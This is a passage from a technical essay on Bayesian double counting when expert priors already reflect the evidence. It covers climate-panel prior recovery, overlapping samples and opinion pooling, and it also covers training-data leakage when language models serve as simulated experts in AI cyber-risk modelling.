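Values of w just below the limit are also suspect, even though the arithmetic allows them. With a w of 0.75, the baseline for a stated Beta(1, 8) would be Beta(1, 0.5), which has a mean of 0.67. A modeller who knows that nobody in the field ever thought attackers would complete this step two times out of three can conclude that w is below 0.75.

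Division also magnifies small errors. If the researcher had said Beta(1, 12) instead of Beta(1, 14), her stated mean would have been 7.7% instead of 6.7%, a difference that could come from rounding. But dividing out ten failures would then have given a baseline mean of 33% instead of 20%. A modeller should therefore be wary of publishing a recovered baseline as if the expert had given it.

Some statisticians object that reversing Bayes' rule allows cheating, because an analyst can choose whatever prior leads to the conclusion he wants. Here the expert's answer limits which priors he can choose, but he could still choose w to favor that conclusion. He should set w, or a range for it, before he calculates the result.

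### Recovering a climate panel's prior

*The role of data and priors in estimating climate sensitivity* (Ikefuji, Magnus and Vasnev, 2023) tries to recover a prior from experts who already knew the data. The experts are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the published research and states a range for climate sensitivity. The paper treats the panel's conclusion as a posterior and the studies the panel reviewed as data, and looks for the prior that would lead from those data to that posterior.

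They worked with the logarithm of climate sensitivity and assumed that it was normally distributed. Write $b_0$ and $\sigma_0$ for the mean and standard deviation of the combined studies, and $b_2$ and $\sigma_2$ for those of the panel's conclusion. The prior then has

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}, \qquad b_1 \;=\; \frac{\sigma_0^2\,b_2-\sigma_2^2\,b_0}{\sigma_0^2-\sigma_2^2}.$$

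This requires $\sigma_2$ to be smaller than $\sigma_0$, which it wasn't at first. For the panel's fifth report, from 2013, Ikefuji and colleagues used fourteen studies after dropping an outlier. If those studies were independent, their combined standard deviation would be 0.27, but the panel's was 0.53. For the sixth report, from 2021, the figures were 0.10 and 0.27. In both cases the panel was less certain than the studies seemed to justify, so no prior could have produced its conclusion.

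They concluded that the studies must be strongly correlated and therefore contain much less information than they appear to. A prior exists only if the correlation between any two studies is above 0.83 for the fifth report and above 0.88 for the sixth. High correlations are plausible, since many of the studies analyse the same temperature records. But the panel could also have distrusted the studies' stated precision for other reasons, and the calculation can't distinguish between the two explanations.

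The results for two assumed correlations follow, as median sensitivities in degrees Celsius.

| Report | Assumed correlation | Combined studies | Recovered prior | Panel's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 0.90 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Fifth | 0.95 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Sixth | 0.90 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Sixth | 0.95 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

Ikefuji and colleagues conclude that the panel's prior was too low in the fifth report and too high in the sixth. They point out that a consistent panel would have used the conclusion of its fifth report, with a median of 2.9°C, as its prior for the sixth. Conferences and climate news could have changed its members' minds in the eight years between, but at a correlation of 0.95, that evidence would have needed a median of about 4°C. Ikefuji and colleagues suspect the scientists overcompensated for having started too low.

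I find the direction of these results more believable than their size, but even the direction is fragile. Raising the assumed correlation for the sixth report from 0.90 to 0.95 lowers the recovered prior by almost 2°C. At 0.99 the prior would be about 3.2°C, close to the panel's previous conclusion, though the researchers consider 0.99 too high because the studies would then hardly have influenced the panel. An earlier version of the work, *The perception of climate sensitivity* (Ikefuji and Magnus, 2020), summarised the same fifteen studies differently, with medians between 2.2 and 3.0°C. It put the panel's prior for the fifth report between 3 and 4°C, above the panel's conclusion instead of below it.

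The method also assumes that the panel counted the studies exactly once. If its members had already taken them into account and then weighed them again, dividing once would still leave the studies' evidence in the recovered prior. That evidence would have pulled the prior down towards the studies' 2.8°C, so double counting would not explain the high prior in the sixth report.

An AI risk modeller could try the same calculation on a published expert estimate, but would need to know which evaluations the experts used and how strongly those evaluations were correlated. The climate example shows how much the result depends on the correlation.

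### When part of a sample overlaps

Sometimes an analyst knows how many observations two sources share but not which ones. Zeckhauser (1971), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, gives the example of examiners who must agree on a grade for a doctoral candidate. Each has formed an opinion partly from answers the others also heard, and it would be awkward and difficult to work out which answers those were.

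He solved a simple version of the problem. Two investigators have samples of size $n_1$ and $n_2$ from a normal distribution with known variance, and m observations appear in both. Each investigator reports only an average. The two averages are correlated because of the shared observations, and together they are worth a single sample of size

$$N \;=\; \frac{n_1 n_2\,(n_1+n_2-2m)}{n_1 n_2-m^2}.$$

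The best combined estimate weights each average by the number of observations that only that investigator has, $n_1 - m$ and $n_2 - m$.

In Zeckhauser's example, two samples of 30 and 40 observations share 10. The formula gives an effective sample size of 1,200 × 50 / 1,100, or about 54.5. Adding the samples would give 70, and removing the duplicates would give 60. The formula's result is about 5.5 below 60 because we don't know which observations are the duplicates. The sample averages are 3.93 and 4.25, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so the combined estimate is 4.122.

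Changing the overlap in this example shows how quickly information disappears:

| Shared observations | Simple total | Distinct observations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 70 | 60 | 54.5 |
| 20 | 70 | 50 | 45 |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 40 |

In the last row, the smaller sample lies entirely inside the larger one and adds no information. Likewise, data that an expert has already seen in full add nothing to the expert's prior. If $n_2 = m$, the formula reduces to $N = n_1$, and the weight on the second sample is zero. The researcher's stated prior is equivalent to fifteen attempts, ten of which come from the evaluation, so combining it with the evaluation still gives fifteen.

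The formula is exact only for normally distributed data. For data recorded as successes and failures, it can be too pessimistic. For example, if all ten attempts failed and the researcher knew about five of them, the modeller can add five failures without knowing which five the researcher knew about. The modeller also needs to know m. An inventory of what each expert has read may supply it for a single evaluation, but probably not for years of scattered reading.

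Engineers who combine readings from several sensors often don't know how much the information in them overlaps. One method they use is covariance intersection, which *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) explains for two estimates with unknown correlation. It takes a weighted average of the two precisions instead of adding them. If two sensors each report a variance of 1, treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5, which would be unjustified if one reading were a copy of the other. Covariance intersection leaves the variance at 1.

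For a single parameter, the most precise result this method allows is the more precise of the two sources, as in the last row of the table, where the overlap is as large as possible. The researcher's prior is worth fifteen attempts and the evaluation has ten, so the method would keep her prior and ignore the evaluation. This is correct if she has absorbed the whole evaluation and cautious if she hasn't. But if her prior were worth only five attempts, the method would keep the evaluation and discard her judgement, which seems a serious drawback when the modeller consulted her because the evaluation left things out.

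### Several experts who read the same reports

Experts who have read the same reports overlap with one another as well as with the data. The earlier formula for two correlated benchmarks extends to k experts whose estimates are equally precise. If the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is then $(1+(k-1)r)/k$ times the variance of one estimate, so the panel is worth

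$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

independent experts. If two experts have equally large samples, r is the fraction of observations they share, and the formula gives the same answer as Zeckhauser's.

With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as just under two. With a correlation of r, no number of experts can provide more information than 1/r independent ones. If the correlation is 0.2, nine experts are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, so a modeller gains more by finding experts who know different things than by adding more of the same kind. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, argues for training experts to have relatively independent opinions, or for modelling their dependence if that isn't possible.

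In the 1980s, statisticians worked out how dependence between information sources affects risk and decision analysis. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) adds that the value of each further source can fall rapidly when the sources are dependent. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) examines dependence that arises because experts share information, and reports some surprising effects on the final estimate.

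An analyst would need a good estimate of r to correct for all this, and a panel of nine that answers a question once can't supply it. *Combining forecasts*, a review by Clemen (1989), reports that simple averages of forecasts often do about as well as more complex methods, and that weights based on estimated correlations have tended to perform badly. That is a reason to weight the experts equally, but not to treat them as independent when stating how uncertain their average is. The analyst could calculate that uncertainty for several values of r.

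### Averaging or multiplying

The rule for combining the experts' distributions matters as much as the weights. Averaging and multiplying treat shared evidence very differently.

A linear average adds the distributions together and divides by their number. SaferAI does this when it draws from one expert's answers at a time. A geometric average multiplies the distributions after raising each to a power, with powers that add up to one. Suppose every expert has updated on the same likelihood L. With weights $v_1, \dots, v_k$,

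$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\big(p_i(\theta)\,L(\theta)\big)^{v_i} \;=\; L(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i(\theta)^{v_i},$$

so the shared evidence counts once. If the modeller multiplies the distributions without the weights, L appears k times.

In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) recommend geometrically averaging experts' probabilities when the experts have the same information, and multiplying them when each has private information. If climate experts who share all their evidence each say 90%, the group should also say 90%. But if each started much lower and reached 90% because of different evidence, the group should be more confident than any of its members.

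When new evidence arrives that everyone can see, geometric averaging also gives the same result whether each expert updates before the modeller combines their distributions or the modeller updates the combined distribution afterwards. With linear averaging, the order can change the result, so someone could influence it by choosing when to release an evaluation.

Most panels fall between Dietrich and List's two cases. The three researchers in the earlier example all moved to Beta(1, 14) after reading about the same ten failures. Suppose each then makes five attempts of their own and doesn't share the results. The first has no successes, the second has one and the third has two, so they state Beta(1, 19), Beta(2, 18) and Beta(3, 17).

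The correct combination starts from the experts' shared Beta(1, 14) and adds three successes and twelve failures from the private attempts. The table compares it with the simpler rules.

| Method | Combined distribution | Mean | Chance that attackers succeed more than 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count shared evidence once | Beta(4, 26) | 0.133 | 14% |
| Linear average | Mixture of the three | 0.100 | 11% |
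| Geometric average | Beta(2, 18) | 0.100 | 8% |
| Multiply | Beta(4, 52) | 0.071 | 0.2% |

Multiplying gives by far the worst answer, because it counts the ten failures and the shared starting opinion three times each. Both averages are also too low. The three researchers succeeded in 20% of their private attempts, but the shared failures lower each one's answer, and averaging the answers doesn't add up the private evidence that offsets those failures. The correct mean is higher than two of the three researchers' own means and higher than their average.

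To get the correct answer, the modeller can multiply the three distributions and divide by the shared one twice:

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \frac{p_1(\theta)\,p_2(\theta)\,p_3(\theta)}{p_c(\theta)^{2}},$$

where $p_c$ is Beta(1, 14). He has to know what the shared evidence said, and dividing by a badly estimated $p_c$ can fail in the ways described above. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, make the general point that the ideal combination usually requires more than the experts' final distributions. The analyst may also need their priors, their likelihoods and the dependence between their data. They know of no combination rule that everyone accepts.

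Averaging would be more defensible if the modeller knew how much information the researchers shared (fifteen of each one's twenty attempts' worth) but not what it showed. By the correlation formula, the panel would then be worth 1.2 experts, or about 24 attempts, and its best estimate would be the plain average of 0.100. With an evidence file that records the ten failures and the original Beta(1, 4), he can improve the estimate to 0.133.

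*On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024), a paper on tracking moving objects with several sensors, similarly describes averaging rules as immune to double counting, even when the correlations between sources are unknown. In a risk model, averaging prevents double counting only of evidence the experts share with one another. If the modeller then updates their average on the ten failures the experts already knew about, he still counts those failures twice.

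### Reporting judgement and data separately

The modeller can also compare the experts' judgement with the data instead of merging them, as Veen and colleagues did with the financial directors' forecasts. He would present two estimates for the attack step. The researcher's Beta(1, 14) has a mean of 6.7% and gives a 95% chance that the true value is below 19%. The evaluation alone, with a uniform prior, gives Beta(1, 11), which has a mean of 8.3% and a 95% chance that the true value is below 24%.

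Comparing the expert's answer with the data, instead of merging them, avoids any second multiplication, so the modeller doesn't need to know w. It also makes sense when nobody has tested the experts on questions with known answers. Updating a prior assumes that its width reflects the expert's uncertainty, and an overconfident expert's prior can outweigh good data without anyone noticing. Updating also assumes that the expert and the statistician have the same model in mind. The expert may be thinking of attackers who retry until they succeed, while the beta-binomial model treats every attempt alike. A comparison can reveal this difference, which merging would hide.

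The drawback is that someone still has to decide what to believe. A model that multiplies the probabilities of five steps needs one number for each, so the modeller would have to run it twice. If the figures were the same at every step, the chance of overall success would be about 1.3 in a million using the expert's figure and about 4 in a million using the evaluation's. Readers who see 6.7% and 8.3% side by side may also merge them, because they could easily take the second as independent support for the first. The modeller should therefore say next to the figures that the expert had read the evaluation.

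Reporting the two separately is most useful when w is very uncertain and the decision depends on it, or when the estimates disagree. If the modeller has good reason to think w is between 0.8 and 1, the discounted update gives a narrower answer that he can use in the rest of the model. But if the researcher had read about the ten failures and still said 25%, an update would pull her estimate towards zero and produce a compromise that neither she nor the evaluators believed. It would be better to ask her why the failures hadn't persuaded her, since she may know that real attackers have a tool the laboratory left out.

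## Do language models used as experts have the same problem?

Some risk modellers now get estimates from people like the security researcher and from LLM-simulated experts, which are large language models prompted to give estimates in place of human experts. If the model's training text described the ten failed attempts, updating its prior on the evaluation could count them twice. The modeller can't get a reliable list of everything the model was trained on, but he can run tests on it that would be impossible with a person.

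### Why modellers use them, and how

Researchers use language models as experts mainly to save time and money. SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks need thousands of estimates, and its human experts had to work part-time for weeks or months on just one of the nine. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reran three published expert studies with language models for about $180 in usage fees.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes how SaferAI gets its simulated estimates. A prompt tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as a particular kind of security expert and gives it a benchmark task and the baseline value of a parameter. The model breaks the task into steps, judges how hard they are, and gives an estimate with an interval. SaferAI used a single round because a second made little difference in early trials. One human expert then checked all the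 results for implausible values.

Other researchers ask for a distribution directly. Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, told language models to answer in a form such as Beta(1, 1). Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, wanted priors for statistical models that predict an outcome, such as a disease, from several measurements. They wrote a request in two parts, had a language model rephrase each part ten times, and combined the rephrasings into 100 versions. For each version, the language model gave a mean and standard deviation for the weight of each measurement. The prior was the mixture of those 100 normal distributions.

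### What the training text may contain

A model's training text could include the developer's report on an evaluation, news stories about it, and the opinions of security experts who had already taken it into account. The resulting prior has an overlap weight, w, as a human's does. But training isn't Bayesian updating, so we have no particular reason to expect w to be near 1. A widely discussed incident might influence the model far too much, while a result in an obscure appendix might hardly influence it at all.

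Even when the data are in the prompt, a model may not update on them correctly. Capstick and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo 25 examples from a dataset and worked out how its predictions had changed. The change was roughly what Bayes' rule requires on a diabetes dataset, but not on a heart disease dataset.

In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the experts, and the study also used the model's own Cybench score to represent current AI. That score came out with the model, so the model's training text probably didn't contain it, but may well have contained the scores of earlier systems. This isn't a problem for SaferAI's method, which asks conditional questions and doesn't update the answers. But someone who took the simulated estimates as priors and updated them on those earlier scores would risk counting the scores twice.

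### How good are the priors?

Capstick and colleagues tested priors from three language models on one invented dataset, four public medical ones and a private one. The private dataset covered 371 days on which clinicians had established whether people with dementia had a urinary tract infection. On this dataset, each model's priors gave more accurate predictions than a vague prior, no matter how many of the days the researchers used as data. This is good evidence that the priors contain real knowledge, since no model could have seen the private records. However, in 2024 the team had published a paper on detecting these infections, so a model trained later could have learned the findings without seeing the records.

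Selby and colleagues had less success. They compared the models' priors with those of six psychology researchers, who had described typical effect sizes and correlations in their fields. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the researchers'. They also asked the models for typical December temperatures and rainfall in 25 cities. Many of the answers conflicted with the weather records so badly that they were worth almost no data. The training text probably included many of these climate figures, since they are easy to find online. A modeller therefore can't assume that a prior reflects a result just because the language model was trained on it.

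The prior's precision doesn't tell an analyst much about whether the model has already absorbed the data either. Selby and colleagues found that effective sample size depended more on the model than on the question, and Mistral 7B sometimes gave priors equivalent to more than a thousand observations. In one of Capstick's tests, GPT-3.5-turbo was told only that an invented quantity depended linearly on three others. For the first of the three weights, it typically gave a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.12, when the true weight was 2. That narrow distribution couldn't have come from absorbed data, because the quantity was invented.

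SaferAI compared its simulated experts with the nine humans who had worked on the ransomware model. For probabilities, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. The simulated experts were also less consistent. For some parameters, they expected less help from an AI system that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only easier tasks, although the prompt said the first system could solve the easier tasks too.

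The close agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulated priors exclude any particular piece of evidence. The humans and the model started from the same baseline values and may have learned from the same public reports.

### Using a model that predates the evidence

A language model's training text ends at a cut-off date. If that date is earlier than the evaluation, w should be zero, and the modeller can update the model's prior on all ten failures. Later news does not change a saved copy of the model, just as it does not change the published SPAR-H method for estimating human error.

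Lorenz and Fritz used cut-offs to check their results. They gave simulated experts the Cybench scores of all but one AI system and asked for the missing score. The average error was 4.5 percentage points with GPT-5.1, whose cut-off was September 2024, and 4.9 points with Claude Opus 4.1, whose cut-off was January 2025. For systems whose scores appeared after those dates, the errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points. Memorised scores therefore probably explain little of the accuracy, but there were only eleven such systems for one model and eight for the other, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

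Published cut-offs are only approximate, and later fine-tuning can add newer information. An older model also knows less about everything else, which makes old and new models hard to compare. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) demonstrates this with backtests, in which a model "forecasts" events that have already happened. The usual test for leaked answers is whether the model does better on events before its cut-off than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie divided questions into earlier and later groups, all settled at least 30 days after the cut-off, so the training text couldn't have contained the answers. Four of five leading models still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which normally counts as a sign of leakage. The explanation that doesn't involve leakage is that models know more about the period near their cut-off.

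Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate leakage from this legitimate knowledge. Their solutions include looking for a sudden jump in error at a known cut-off, and comparing the model with a second one that can't have seen the answers but whose knowledge goes out of date in the same way. When they applied these methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage, and none in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual test.

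A risk modeller could borrow the second idea. Suppose an old model gives 20% for the attack step in the running example, with a prior worth five attempts, and a model trained after the evaluation gives 8%. The earlier formula for comparing experts who have and haven't seen the evidence gives a w of 0.75. But the newer model may also have learned about better defences. Suppose that on a similar step that nobody has evaluated, the old model gives 20% and the new one 16%. If the estimate for the first step would also have dropped to 16% without the evaluation, the evaluation explains only the drop from 16% to 8%, and w is 0.5.

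This correction works only if the old model is good enough. Zhang and Stadie warn that a weak comparison model makes leakage look larger than it is. To predate every Cybench result, a model would need a cut-off before August 2024. It would then know very little about how attackers use AI today, so its prior might be poor even if it were free of double counting.

### Asking with and without the evidence

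The randomised comparison that needed about 80 human experts in each group is easy to run with a language model. The modeller can ask it the same question hundreds of times in independent runs, including the evaluation in half of the prompts. If the model predates the evaluation, the difference between the two sets of answers shows how much the results change its answers. If the model was trained on the evaluation, the results can still influence its answers when the prompt omits them, so the comparison can mislead just as it does with human experts who have all read the evaluation.

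Lorenz and Fritz varied what their simulated experts could see. When they hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, the correlation between estimated and actual Cybench scores was −0.22. When they showed everything, it was 0.97, and most of the improvement came from the systems' names. The model can use a name to reason about how capable a system is, but also to recall anything in its training text about that system's results. The experiment shows that the estimates depend on information, but it can't show how much of that information came from the prompt.

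Double counting may have occurred in another of their experiments. Lorenz and Fritz used GPT-5.1 to rerun a 2019 expert study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, then added observations made after 2018 to the prompt. The model's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. They present this as updating the study with evidence that the original panel never saw, which is true of the human panel, but the Antarctic observations came out in 2023, well before GPT-5.1's cut-off. If the model's estimates already reflected them, adding them to the prompt counted them twice. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the size of the change is right. Repeating the experiment on a model with an earlier cut-off would help settle this.

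Telling the model to ignore what it knows is unreliable, as it was with Fischhoff's students. Zhang and Stadie cite earlier work in which such instructions failed to suppress recall.

### Testing for memorised text

A modeller can also check whether the language model can reproduce the evidence. Capstick and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the column names and first few rows of their four public datasets and asked it to continue. It reproduced the next part of the heart disease and breast cancer datasets exactly, and much of the other two. It did less well on rows chosen at random. The researchers concluded that memorised rows were unlikely to have affected the priors, because the prompts used to elicit the priors had only described the task and named the measurements.

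Even if a model hasn't memorised the rows of these public datasets, it can still double count them. Researchers have analysed the datasets many times and reported which measurements predict the disease. A model could learn those conclusions, and its prior would then partly reflect the data the analyst is about to use.

Selby and colleagues tested recognition rather than recall by showing models a single row from each of 11 datasets, without column names, and asking which dataset it came from. GPT-3.5 identified six, Gemini 1.5 Pro five and Llama 2 70B two. The researchers ran this test because they suspected leakage in a different task, filling in missing values, but a modeller could also use it to check whether a particular evaluation was in a model's training data.

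Lorenz and Fritz asked GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 for each system's Cybench score without giving any other information. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about four times and three times their respective errors when they could see the other scores. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores gives an error of 20.0 points, so GPT-5.1 seems to have remembered almost nothing useful. Opus 4.1 either remembered some scores or knew which systems were generally strong.

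A model can fail all these tests and still have a prior that reflects the evidence. Zhang and Stadie calculate that moving a forecast halfway towards the true outcome removes three quarters of its squared error. For example, if a forecast of 60% rises to 80% for an event that happened, the squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.04. So a memory too faint to reproduce could still make the model look much more skilful than it is.

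*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead checks the claims in a model's answer one by one. If a claim depends on information from after the chosen date, the method generates a new answer without it. The method can catch only what the model writes in its answer. In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study, most of the experts simulated by Opus 4.1 based their ransom estimates on a figure of $165,000. The figure appeared in the model's reasoning traces but in none of the explanations it gave with its answers.

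### Keeping later results out of web searches

An early cut-off doesn't protect against this if the model can search the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 settled forecasting questions. For 71% of them, at least one page that passed the filter contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. When a model forecast with pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the answer, its average squared error was 0.10, compared with 0.24 with leak-free pages.

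*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why the filters fail. Sites update old pages without changing the date, sidebars show current headlines, and search engines often don't know when a page first appeared. Even a correctly dated page can leak information, because the search engine may rank it highly because of later events. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a defence with four layers: a date filter, a language model that looks for later information in the results, date limits on other tools, and a block on sites that report the outcomes. A simpler option for a risk modeller is to turn search off and put a dated evidence file in the prompt.

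### Five personas are not five experts

Asking the same language model again produces no new evidence, so a hundred of its answers do not amount to a very large panel. Giving it a different persona also changes its answers surprisingly little. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced their five security specialist personas with five identical "superforecasters", the average estimates moved by only 2 to 3 percentage points. Two human panels that had answered the same questions differed by 16.6 points.

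Answers vary more between models than between personas on the same model. In the ransomware study, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of one another's answers, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models hardly changed. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend disagreement between models as a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel.

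Even so, two models can make the same mistake. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The human experts based their estimates of the ransom on $550,000. Four of the five GPT-5.1 personas and four of the five Opus 4.1 personas instead started from the average over all victims, about $165,000. The one Opus persona that had started from the right figure then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because its estimate was an outlier. Clearer wording fixed the problem, but a modeller who treated the agreement of eight simulated experts as strong evidence would have been badly misled.

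If the errors of any two personas have a correlation of 0.9, then by the earlier formula for correlated experts, five personas provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts, and so do a hundred. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as with the three researchers who had all read about the ten failures, and it can cause a larger error than updating twice. If five personas all give Beta(1, 14), treating them as independent would cut the mean from 6.7% to 1.8%.

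Combining models from several companies helps only to the extent that their training text differs, and much of that text probably comes from the same public sources. If a panel includes both people and models, and the people have published their views on AI and hacking, the models may partly repeat those views. The modeller would then count the same people's opinions twice.
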